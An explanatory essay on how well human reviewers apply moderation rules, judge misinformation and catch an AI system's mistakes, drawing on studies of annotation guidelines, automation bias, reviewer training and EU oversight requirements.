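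Content moderators apply very detailed policies. In 2021, a whistleblower shared 300 pages of Facebook's guidelines for moderators. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small language model for labelling content, describes policies for frontline staff as "black and white codes" that leave as little as possible to personal judgment. Staff can escalate hard cases, but there are so many posts that only a tiny fraction can get a slow, careful review. Meta's reviewers may also have job aids on screen, including pop-up definitions of certain words and a tool that highlights slurs.

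### One post and two questions

Suppose somebody posts "Cyclists are cockroaches" on a platform whose rule 3 bans comparing people to insects because of their religion, ethnicity or nationality. A reviewer who cycles to work may find the post offensive and still consistently judge that it doesn't break rule 3, because the rule doesn't protect cyclists. She should leave the post up.

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call instructions that invite opinion "descriptive" and instructions that impose one standard "prescriptive". They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The participants did not check a machine's decisions.

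| Question | Reference material | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

People given only a short definition agreed with each other no more than people who gave their own opinion, so the detail in the guidelines seems to have mattered far more than the wording of the question. The same posts also tended to divide both groups. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little guidance fall back on their own views.

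With the guidelines, people were much more likely to apply the less common label to the same posts. The published figures imply that this label made up about 17% of answers with the guidelines and about 20% without them, so the gain in agreement didn't come from people giving nearly every post the same label.

This effect is far larger than the one Budak and colleagues found for civility, where a practice exercise barely changed agreement among crowd workers. A hate speech guideline may settle many posts at once, for example with a rule on how to treat a particular slur, while civility depends more on tone. All 200 posts came from one existing collection, so the gain could be smaller elsewhere.

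Written rules may well improve consistency less in a moderator's queue, because software has already removed many of the obvious violations. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), people compared different AI models' readings of the same written policy on posts where the models disagreed, and agreement among these people was low (kappa 0.27). Agreement also depends on the kind of content. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.71 for adult content and 0.25 for scams. Reviewers can usually see nudity, but they may not be able to tell from a post alone whether an offer is honest.

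Reviewers can also misapply a clear policy. For *PAM* (2025), experienced annotators rated AI answers for compliance with written policies, after a pilot with 20 examples. In the pilot, annotators confused good answers with compliant ones and marked answers down because the user's question was badly worded. A longer policy wouldn't necessarily fix these problems, so annotators need practice and feedback.

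Rules don't remove the influence of reviewers' backgrounds either. Hettiachchi and colleagues found that accuracy differed by political leaning even among workers who had definitions and examples. Röttger and colleagues cite a study by Sap and colleagues in which targeted instructions reduced but didn't eliminate racial bias in hate speech labels. Röttger and colleagues recommend recruiting a diverse group of annotators even for prescriptive tasks.

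### Facts and violations

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people are more likely to say yes when asked whether a comment contains obscene language than when asked whether it breaks a rule that bans obscene language, though both questions ought to get the same answer.

The researchers asked Mechanical Turk workers about four sets of 2,000 items each: photos of clothes, photos of meals, photos of dogs, and online comments. For each set, they invented a rule that banned three features, such as a high sugar content in school meals. In the factual condition, 20 people per item said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted the item as a violation if the person reported any of the three features. Another 20 people per item read the rule and said whether the item broke it.

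The factual questions produced more violations in all four sets. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. Telling people the purpose of the factual questions, such as judging whether clothes suited an office or school, didn't remove the difference. The two conditions differed more often on items people found contentious, and answers differed significantly for 63% of such meals.

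Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm somebody. Part of the gap might also arise because an item counts as a violation if a person reports any one of three features. If she wrongly reports each absent feature 5% of the time, about 14% of acceptable items will count as violations, compared with 5% if she answers a single question with the same error rate. People reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often in the factual condition, which suggests that these errors aren't the whole explanation. But people in the other condition selected features to justify a verdict, so those who saw no violation had less reason to select any.

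By this classification, Röttger and colleagues' question about "the criteria for hate speech" is also factual, because reviewers have to decide what a post is, not whether its author broke a rule. The same reviewers, applying the same guidelines to the same posts, might therefore give fewer positive answers if they had to decide whether there was a violation.

The choice of question also affects anyone who checks a model trained on the answers. Balagopalan and colleagues trained models on either factual or rule-based labels and tested them against people's direct judgments of violations. The models trained on factual labels wrongly flagged more items. For comments, switching a small model to rule-based labels raised accuracy by 5.5%, while replacing it with a larger model raised accuracy by 2.1%. However, results for comments varied a lot between training runs.

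Suppose people find a banned feature in 250 of 1,000 comments but judge that only 180 of those 250 break the rule. A model that has perfectly learned the labels for whether the feature is present will flag all 250. Reviewers who apply the rule will overturn 70 of those flags, or 28%, and a supervisor might wrongly conclude that the reviewers are too lenient. If the only question on the review form is whether the feature is present, reviewers will confirm the flags and nobody will notice that the model is too strict.

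A model trained on opinions can cause a similar problem. If enough raters dislike "Cyclists are cockroaches", the model will flag it, and a reviewer who follows rule 3 will have to overturn the flag. Before deploying a model, a platform should therefore test it on answers to the same question its reviewers will face.

Researchers can also avoid differences in threshold by asking reviewers to compare posts, since a strict reviewer and a lenient one can make the same choice. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), 1,854 US adults read a policy resembling X's and chose which of two posts was more likely to violate it. Such comparisons are useful for studying whether people rank posts alike, but a moderator usually has to decide about one post at a time.

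### Checking news with and without evidence

A rule against false news doesn't tell a reviewer whether a story is false. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021) tested whether evidence helps. US workers on Mechanical Turk rated how misleading news articles were, from 1 to 7. The researchers randomly assigned them to read the article only, to search for evidence as well, or to read up to four links the searchers had found. The links included the most popular choices among liberals, moderates and conservatives.

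The final analysis covered 368 articles. Facebook's software had flagged about half of them as worth fact-checking, and the rest were popular articles that no machine had flagged. In each condition, 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives rated every article. Four journalists, who also searched for evidence, provided the standard for comparison.

| | Article only | Own search | Supplied links |
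|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among individual raters (intraclass correlation) | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Correlation between liberals' and conservatives' average ratings | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Correlation between one lay rater and one journalist | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Liberals needed to match one journalist | 3.5 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Conservatives needed to match one journalist | More than 18 | 5.5 | 9.7 |

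The last two rows show the number of people whose average rating predicts a journalist's rating as well as another journalist's does. Searching reduced the number of liberals needed by about 40% and the number of conservatives by more than two-thirds.

Politics still made more difference than searching on this measure. Liberals who read only the article matched the journalists better than conservatives who also searched. It took 3.5 of these liberals to equal one journalist, compared with 5.5 of the conservatives. But the journalists may have shared some of the liberals' views, and Resnick and colleagues say they can't tell whether the gap reflects bias or differences in expertise.

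The correlation between liberals' and conservatives' ratings avoids this problem because it doesn't assume the journalists are right. Less random variation in the ratings explains only a little of its rise. Based on how much individuals agreed, the ratings of two politically mixed groups of 18 would correlate at about 0.93 without research and 0.94 to 0.95 with it. The evidence therefore seems to have brought liberals and conservatives closer together.

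Most of that benefit came from political articles in the set that Facebook had flagged, for which the correlation rose from 0.69 without research to 0.81 with searching and 0.79 with supplied links. For the popular articles, it stayed at 0.83 with searching and rose to 0.85 with links.

Only 28% of the people assigned to the search condition also qualified for the main task, compared with 41% of those assigned to read only the article and 39% of those assigned to get links. The raters who searched may therefore have been more diligent from the start. This is much less of a concern for the supplied links, which improved individual ratings by about as much as searching did. Facebook funded the study, and Resnick had been a paid consultant to the company.

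Searching online can also make people more likely to believe false stories. *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) found this effect mainly among people whose search engines returned poor information. According to Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*, the researchers asked 3,006 people about recently published stories, and those encouraged to search were 19% more likely to rate false claims as true. Repeated experiments gave similar results.

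The two findings may be compatible. Participants in Resnick and colleagues' study rated articles weeks or months after publication, when better information may have been available. The studies also used different measures. If searching made someone slightly more trusting of every article, her ratings would correlate with the journalists' as well as before, but she would accept more false stories. Aslett and colleagues found that searching also increased belief in true news from low-quality sources, so some of the effect could come from a lower threshold for believing any article.

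A platform that wants lay reviewers to check news could therefore give them good links instead of just telling them to search, and could also train them. Resnick and colleagues cite a study in which two 75-minute lessons on finding and interpreting outside evidence improved students' searches and reasoning. None of these tests included AI advice on whether a story was true, which could help or mislead people.

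### What platforms publish about trained moderators

Professional moderators get much more training than the participants in these experiments. Meta says it gives "several weeks of training" to reviewers who handle allegedly illegal content, and that it regularly trains and tests its human reviewers after they start. It also says it audits random samples of decisions made by its reviewers and its software. These audits could show whether reviewers follow the policy consistently if Meta released the results, but its published accuracy indicator covers only the software.

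In the first half of 2025, the number of pieces of ordinary content that Facebook restored after users complained was 35% of the number they complained about. The proportion was 55% for adult nudity and 12% for hateful conduct. Software had made 94% of the nudity removals and about half of the hateful conduct removals. The lower proportion for hateful conduct could mean that people make fewer mistakes than software, or that appeal reviewers find errors about hate harder to spot than errors about nudity. The figures don't separate appeals against people's decisions from appeals against software's, and some of the restorations relate to complaints from earlier periods.

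Meta's main accuracy figure is the share of automated actions that it later reverses, which is 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. For ordinary content on Facebook, the rate ranges from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. Meta notes that it reverses some actions for reasons other than error and never reverses some mistaken ones.

New EU reporting rules don't show how well human moderators judge posts. The standard template requires accuracy indicators for automated tools and the number of human moderators, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*.

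*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports in this format. Facebook reported 100% accuracy for its automated moderation but only 52% recall, meaning it caught about half of the violations. Both figures can be true if nearly all posts are harmless and the accuracy was rounded up. YouTube reported 0.15% recall for users' content, which is so low that it may be a reporting error.

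Outsiders often can't tell whether a person or software made a moderation decision. X marked nearly all its decisions in the EU's public database as non-automated, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X usually made them on the day the content appeared. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but didn't mark any decision in the database as fully automated.

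Independent reviewers often disagree with platforms' moderation decisions. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and other platforms, including posts they removed or left up. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the Centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of cases where it could review the content. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports a figure of 52% for resolved disputes across the EU's out-of-court bodies.

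These rates cover only disputed decisions, and people mostly dispute decisions they think are wrong, so they can't be taken as error rates for all moderation. Suppose a platform makes a million decisions and gets 1% of them wrong. If users dispute 30% of the wrong decisions and 0.3% of the right ones, about half of all disputes will involve a mistake. The same applies to the platforms' internal appeals, where Creatives Unite's *DSA* reports that companies reversed 30% of 165 million disputed decisions.

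When a platform rewrites a rule, it could also test how the change affects reviewers by giving them the same sample of posts before and after, while a comparison group keeps using the old version. Restoration rates can't replace this test, because the posts, the software and the people who appeal all change over time. Meta has begun to use more advanced AI systems for enforcement, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). These systems may also change the mix of posts that its human reviewers see.

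### When everyone follows the same bad rule

Rule 3 protects people from insults about their religion, ethnicity or nationality, but it doesn't mention disability. If somebody compares disabled people to cockroaches, 20 well-trained reviewers will all leave the post up, and another reviewer using the same guidelines will reach the same decision on appeal. People asked for their own opinion would agree less, but many would notice the problem.

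Röttger and colleagues' experiment can't show how often this happens because it measured only agreement. Resnick and colleagues' results are more informative, even though their raters shared evidence rather than a rule. Raters given the same links agreed with one another more than raters who did their own searches, and individual raters in both groups matched the journalists about equally well. But in larger groups, the searchers did better. About seven searchers matched a panel of two journalists, compared with about 14 raters given links. About 15 searchers matched three journalists, while even 54 raters given links didn't.

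Resnick and colleagues suspect that people who read the same links made the same mistakes, which averaging can't remove. Differences in who qualified for the search condition could explain some of the result. Even so, groups with supplied links did better than groups that read only the article, so shared material can improve judgments overall even if it causes some shared mistakes.

An explicit rule is also easier to correct than the private views of thousands of reviewers. Röttger and colleagues argue that written guidelines let other people review and challenge the standard, and that disagreement between annotators is then a sign that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need work. For example, annotators in a 500-post pilot for *Counter with Evidence!* (2026) disagreed about where harsh criticism ends and dehumanising language begins, so the researchers wrote clearer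 definitions and decision rules.

That process works well for a vague rule, but a clear rule that omits something important produces no disagreement to investigate. Somebody who isn't bound by the rule has to notice what is missing. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's decisions and recommends policy changes, can do this. According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), the company had responded to 326 of the board's recommendations by December 2025. A response doesn't necessarily mean that Meta changed the rule.

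Many labelling projects also lose information that would help them find bad rules. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that annotators usually don't record which guideline they relied on, so nobody can trace a wrong label to the guideline behind it. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) surveyed hate speech datasets and found that 48 used a simple majority vote to settle disagreements and only eight used meetings, which give annotators in the minority a chance to explain why the rule may be wrong.

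Meta's reviewers record the policy behind each removal, which lets the company see which rules lead to the most successful appeals. These records won't reveal the gap in rule 3, because a reviewer who leaves a post up has no violated policy to record. To find such gaps, a platform could show people who haven't read its rules a random sample of the posts it left up and ask which ones it should have removed. The group could include people who are often targets of abuse.

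## Does training help people catch an AI system's mistakes?

Practice can make lay reviewers better at checking AI output, but they may lose part of the gain if they see an AI fact-checker's verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind found this in *Human-AI Complementarity*, in which crowd workers checked sentences written by a chatbot. On the sentences the fact-checker was least sure about, practised workers were right 74% of the time on their own and 70% of the time when they saw its explanation, label and confidence.

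### When the machine answers first

A reviewer who sees an answer before forming her own may anchor on it, keeping her judgment close to that answer. *Mitigating knowledge imbalance in AI-advised decision-making through collaborative user involvement* (Gomez, Unberath and Huang, 2023) describes research that found this effect when an AI recommendation appeared immediately. It also cites evidence that novices are more likely than others to follow such recommendations blindly.

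Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, which Romeo and Conti call errors of commission and omission. A moderator who removes a harmless post because software labelled it hate speech makes an error of commission. If she overlooks a threat because the software didn't flag it, she makes an error of omission. A course that uses only flagged posts gives her no practice at avoiding errors of omission.

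According to earlier reviews that Romeo and Conti summarise, heavy mental load and hard-to-verify output both make automation bias worse. When a system is accurate, people come to trust it and stop checking its output.

Making reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's reduces over-reliance, according to experiments cited by Gomez and colleagues, but reviewers need to know enough to have an answer. In Gomez and colleagues' own study, people had to identify uncommon birds, which most couldn't do alone. Letting them help produce the AI's recommendation made them more willing to agree with it and gave them a better opinion of the collaboration. Agreeing more often is useful only when the AI is right, so a tool that feels collaborative isn't necessarily safer.

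### Learning the task or learning where the machine fails

Training in the task teaches reviewers to judge an item themselves, for example by checking a date against a reliable source. Training can also cover the mistakes the AI system tends to make, such as confusing people with the same name, which helps reviewers decide which items deserve more time. This part of the training may go out of date when the supplier changes the model.

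In 2022, MIT News reported on an onboarding method that gradually introduced people to a model so that they could see its strengths and weaknesses for themselves. Jain and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Pinski and colleagues as evidence that people and AI systems are more likely to perform well together if the people learn about the strengths of each.

Knowing that a machine may be wrong doesn't always stop people from relying on it. Gomez and colleagues describe one study in which people followed incorrect recommendations despite being good at the task. In another, people tended to rely on the model even though they knew the data had changed in a way that was likely to make it less accurate.

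A general course about AI might help people interpret what a system shows them. Romeo and Conti found that explanations could increase misplaced trust if they were too technical or too simple, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. Romeo and Conti see more promise in getting people to verify the output than in giving them better explanations.

### Practice with reports of child maltreatment

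In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes the software they use, which calculates a risk score from hundreds of pieces of administrative data. The workers also have the caller's account, which the score doesn't reflect. The county's guidelines strongly encourage them to investigate the highest-scoring reports.

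The county introduced the tool in 2016, but workers had little or no opportunity to learn how it worked or how to use it well, according to *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022). In *Training Towards Critical Use*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) tested whether practice could help. In their randomised online experiment, novices made AI-assisted screening decisions in quick succession, without affecting real families.

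With this practice, the novices came to disagree with the AI in patterns similar to those of experienced workers. Their explanations show that they learned when to rely on its predictions by using the written case narratives, which the AI model couldn't see. This skill is useful because a reviewer who has information the machine lacks can improve on its answer, even if the machine is better at analysing the data.

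But novices can resemble experienced workers without being accurate. Suppose there were a correct decision for each of 100 cases and the AI got 80 right. If experienced workers overruled it 30 times, they might fix 12 of its 20 mistakes but spoil 18 correct decisions. They would then be right in 74 cases, six fewer than the AI, and a novice who copied them perfectly would get the same result. Novices could also overrule the AI as often as experienced workers do, and for similar kinds of family, but in different cases.

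There is some reason to trust the experienced workers, since Gomez and colleagues cite *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* among studies in which experts could tell when to ignore a mistaken recommendation. But Kawakami and colleagues deliberately chose a measure that doesn't require known correct answers. The AI system's score predicts what will happen to a child in the child welfare system, while the worker has to decide whether an investigation is the right response, so even a correct prediction may not settle the decision.

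### Showing evidence or showing a verdict

Fact-checking can usually be scored against an answer key. Jain and colleagues used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's chatbot Gemini. Three raters trained in fact-checking judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the majority judgment counted as the correct answer. The researchers then had 475 people on Prolific check the same sentences without AI help.

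They also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and labelled each sentence. They ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence by how often the valid runs agreed on the label. It labelled 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for an individual crowd worker.

The AI was much less accurate when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the crowd's majority vote. Using the crowd's vote for these sentences and the AI's answer for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is modest because the crowd decided only 15% of the sentences. It may also be slightly overstated, since the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same data.

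Jain and colleagues next divided workers, randomly or nearly so, into ten separate groups that were shown different things. The groups averaged 72 people each. The table compares three of them on the 280 difficult sentences. A person counts as flagging the AI's label whenever her own label differs from it, even if she didn't see the AI's. Here $d'$ measures how well she told the AI's wrong labels from its right ones, and $c$ measures her reluctance to contradict the AI.

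| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 0.9 | +0.1 |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 1.2 | +0.2 |
| Search results, evidence, explanation and label | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% | 1.0 | +0.6 |

(The 45% is calculated from the other figures in the last row.) Search results and quotations seem to have helped people judge the sentences. Adding the AI's explanation and label mainly made people less willing to contradict it, so their accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong. Showing the AI's confidence as well had much the same effect. Accuracy was 84% when the AI was right and again fell sharply when it was wrong.

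The harm from showing the explanation and label is better established than the benefit from showing evidence. The fall in accuracy when the AI was wrong had a p-value below 0.001. The six-point gain from evidence had a p-value of 0.023, which is weaker evidence because nine kinds of help were each compared with no assistance. The gain is still plausible, because supplied links also improved the judgments of lay fact-checkers who had no AI advice.

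Search results without the selected quotations made almost no difference. A debate format, in which people saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't, also made almost no difference. The debate was twice as long as any other kind of help, and people may have ignored it.

Everyone had to complete a short tutorial and pass a quiz. Those who received AI help also learned that the assistant could make mistakes and that they should be critical of it, and a warning appeared above its output. These warnings weren't enough, because many people still followed the assistant when it was wrong. The warnings may have helped somewhat, but the experiment had no group that used the assistant without them.

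Offering people a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right also didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy or reduce their over-reliance on the AI's label.

### When practised people see the verdict

The same pool of crowd workers later returned for another round, in which individuals without AI help judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 difficult sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the unassisted group in the second round.

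Evidence no longer helped the trained reviewers, and showing them the evidence, explanation, label and confidence together reduced their accuracy on the difficult sentences to 70.0%. An office that adds an AI assistant after training its staff could therefore make their work worse, even if the assistant helped beginners. The office would need to retest the assistant as its staff improve.

Jain and colleagues attribute the better unassisted results to practice, both on the study's task and on similar work for other teams. But they didn't randomly assign workers to practise. Workers who found the task difficult may have stopped taking part, which would raise the average even if nobody learned anything.

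Practice may also have done little to improve the accuracy of majority votes. The paper gives their first-round accuracy as 80.6% in one place and 84.7% in another, and their last-round accuracy as 85.8%. If 84.7% is correct, accuracy rose by only 1.1 points, although the last round also had fewer votes per sentence. Practice would then mostly have prevented mistakes that other people's votes already corrected.

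The study's highest combined accuracy, 91.3%, may be partly due to practice too. It came from people who saw search results and evidence for the sentences the AI was unsure about, but the researchers had opened that experiment to everyone who had taken part before. In the last round, combined accuracy was 90.3% with practised people who worked unaided and 90.5% with practised people who saw evidence.

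### Trusting the AI too little

People can also give too little attention to an AI system. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky paid people to classify statements as true or false, and showed some of them an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true.

If 95% of the statements to which an AI gives a 95% probability are true, anyone who accepts all of them will be right 95% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues found that people did significantly worse than this when the AI was confident, because they sometimes overruled it based on their own impressions.

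Participants gave about the right weight to the AI's estimates but too much to their own information. Failing to combine the two properly caused at least 7.7% of their wrong answers. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this only slightly affected the quality of their own information.

The under-reliance that Agarwal and colleagues found seems to contradict the over-reliance in the DeepMind study by Jain and colleagues, but the two results mostly concern different items. Jain and colleagues looked for over-reliance where the AI was unsure and people were better at the task, while Agarwal and colleagues found under-reliance where the AI was confident and usually right. Even in the DeepMind study, people who saw the AI's label and explanation rejected about one in seven of its correct labels.

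A course that teaches only scepticism could do harm. It might prevent some mistakes on the AI's low-confidence answers, but it would encourage people to overrule high-confidence answers that they should usually accept. Feedback on reviewers' own records would be more useful. A reviewer who learns that she was wrong in nine of her last ten disagreements with high-confidence answers has a reason to overrule such answers less often.

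If an organisation can let the AI decide some cases alone, Agarwal and colleagues recommend automating the cases where the AI is confident and giving people the rest. Showing people the AI's estimates for those cases barely improved accuracy. If people must make every decision, the estimates do improve their accuracy, and showing only three levels works about as well as showing exact probabilities.

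### When research makes people surer of a wrong answer

*Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), tests whether people can check answers on subjects they know little about. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the UK, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers and covered contract law, evidence law, surgery or translation from Lojban, an invented language.

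For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read GPT-4's answer, which they knew was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a job aid, a list of questions GPT-4 wrote to guide their research into its answer.

People with the guidance were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so anyone who accepted all its answers would have done slightly better than either group. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the guidance was likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.

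On average, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Several said this was because they had found nothing to contradict it. Finding no contradiction justifies somewhat more confidence, but an unbiased researcher's confidence in wrong answers should still fall on average.

For example, suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research would turn up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. A reviewer who finds no contradiction should become about 80% confident that the answer is right, while one who finds a contradiction should drop to about 33%. Reviewers' average confidence in wrong answers would be about 66%, down from 75% before the research.

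Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Participants may also have overestimated how likely 20 minutes of research was to expose a mistake. If someone thinks it exposes 90% of wrong answers when it really exposes 30%, she will be about 97% confident in an answer after finding nothing wrong with it. Training could correct this by showing reviewers how often they found nothing wrong with an answer that later proved false.

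The research wasn't useless. Participants' confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they had some ability to distinguish them.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 192 people and the weaker model GPT-3.5, also had disappointing results. People who could question the model were right 69% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. Those who also read an argument for each answer scored 73%, which wasn't significantly different from the model's score.

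### Beating the machine without catching its mistakes

Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people working with AI sometimes outperform both the AI and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations from that study and found that people were more often right on factual questions when they had exchanged fewer messages with the model. Many may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answer to the rest.

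People can score well by accepting an AI's answers whenever they don't know their own, even if they have no skill at checking. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers to a four-option test and guesses the rest, while the AI is right 70% of the time, both on the questions she knows and on those she doesn't. Alone, she would score 55%. If she accepts the AI's answers instead of guessing, she will score 82%, compared with 70% for the AI alone, although she catches none of its mistakes on the questions she doesn't know. She loses her advantage over the AI if a better one also gets all the questions she knows right.

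A good combined score therefore doesn't show that people can supervise a system that knows more than they do. Recchia and colleagues argue that new oversight methods should have to beat simply reading the system's own answer. They knew of no published test in which a method had done so with human judges and a leading AI model. Their own experiments tested only simple methods, so the results don't rule out success with better ones.

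### Can training keep up with a better system?

How good a reviewer has to be depends on the accuracy of the system she checks. If a system answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy $a$, and she overrules a share $H$ of its wrong answers and $F$ of its right ones, she improves its overall accuracy only if

$$(1-a)\,H > a\,F, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{H}{F} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

When the system is right 60% of the time, a reviewer must overrule wrong answers at a rate at least 1.5 times the rate at which she overrules right ones, or her changes will lower accuracy. The minimum ratio rises to 19 when the system is right 95% of the time, and to 99 when it is right 99% of the time.

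She could meet the condition by overruling the system only when she is almost certain, but then she would catch very few mistakes. Suppose the system is right 95% of the time and her $d'$ is 1.2, the figure for people who saw evidence in the DeepMind study. Even with the best threshold for overruling it, she would catch only about 3% of its mistakes, and accuracy would barely rise above 95%. If training doubled her $d'$ to 2.4, she could catch about half and raise accuracy to 96.7%. These figures assume bell curves of equal spread.

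Teaching people how much to trust a very accurate system therefore can't raise accuracy much unless they also get better at judging its answers. Raising accuracy isn't always the aim, though, since a missed mistake may do far more harm than a false alarm.

On average, people working with a system more accurate than they are do worse than the system alone. Recchia and colleagues cite this result from Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments. When people were better than the system, the combination did better than either alone.

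Agarwal and colleagues estimate how the results on their fact-checking task would change if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. The best arrangement would still give people a substantial but much smaller share of the cases, and it would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. They didn't run a new experiment with the later model, so the estimate assumes that people would respond to a given probability as they did before.

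Reviewers have a better chance of catching mistakes when they know something the system doesn't. An Allegheny hotline worker has the caller's account, and a voter knows which candidates she chose. Organisations can preserve this advantage by showing reviewers information the system hasn't used and training them to use it.

### Does expertise or background protect people?

The main analysis by Recchia and colleagues adjusted for experience of medicine, law and invented languages, and for native-level English. None of the four significantly predicted how much probability participants gave the correct answers. But the analysis tested for average effects across all 48 questions. Medical experience, for example, would mainly help with the ones about surgery, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit there.

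Experts and non-experts also responded alike to an AI's written explanations in *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), a study of people screening creative work. On subjective criteria, they followed the AI's recommendations 12 percentage points more often when it explained them than when it didn't. The extra agreement wasn't necessarily a mistake, because those criteria had no clear right answer. People who engaged more deeply with the AI's reasons for failing an entry on objective criteria overruled it more often.

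Romeo and Conti describe research in which European Americans preferred to control an AI system, while Chinese participants were more open to it acting on its own. They suggest that such cultural differences could make some groups more vulnerable to automation bias. However, a preference for control doesn't show that someone will catch more mistakes.

These studies don't compare the effects of training across people of different ages, education or politics.

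### What the EU expects of human overseers

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under Article 14, suppliers must provide the systems in a way that lets overseers stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on them. Neither article sets a minimum length of training or a pass mark.

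According to legal research cited by Romeo and Conti, the Act doesn't adequately address automation bias. The DeepMind results suggest one reason for concern, since people warned about an assistant's mistakes still accepted many of them. An organisation could check its overseers more directly by adding outputs with known errors to their normal work. It should also count how many correct outputs they overrule.
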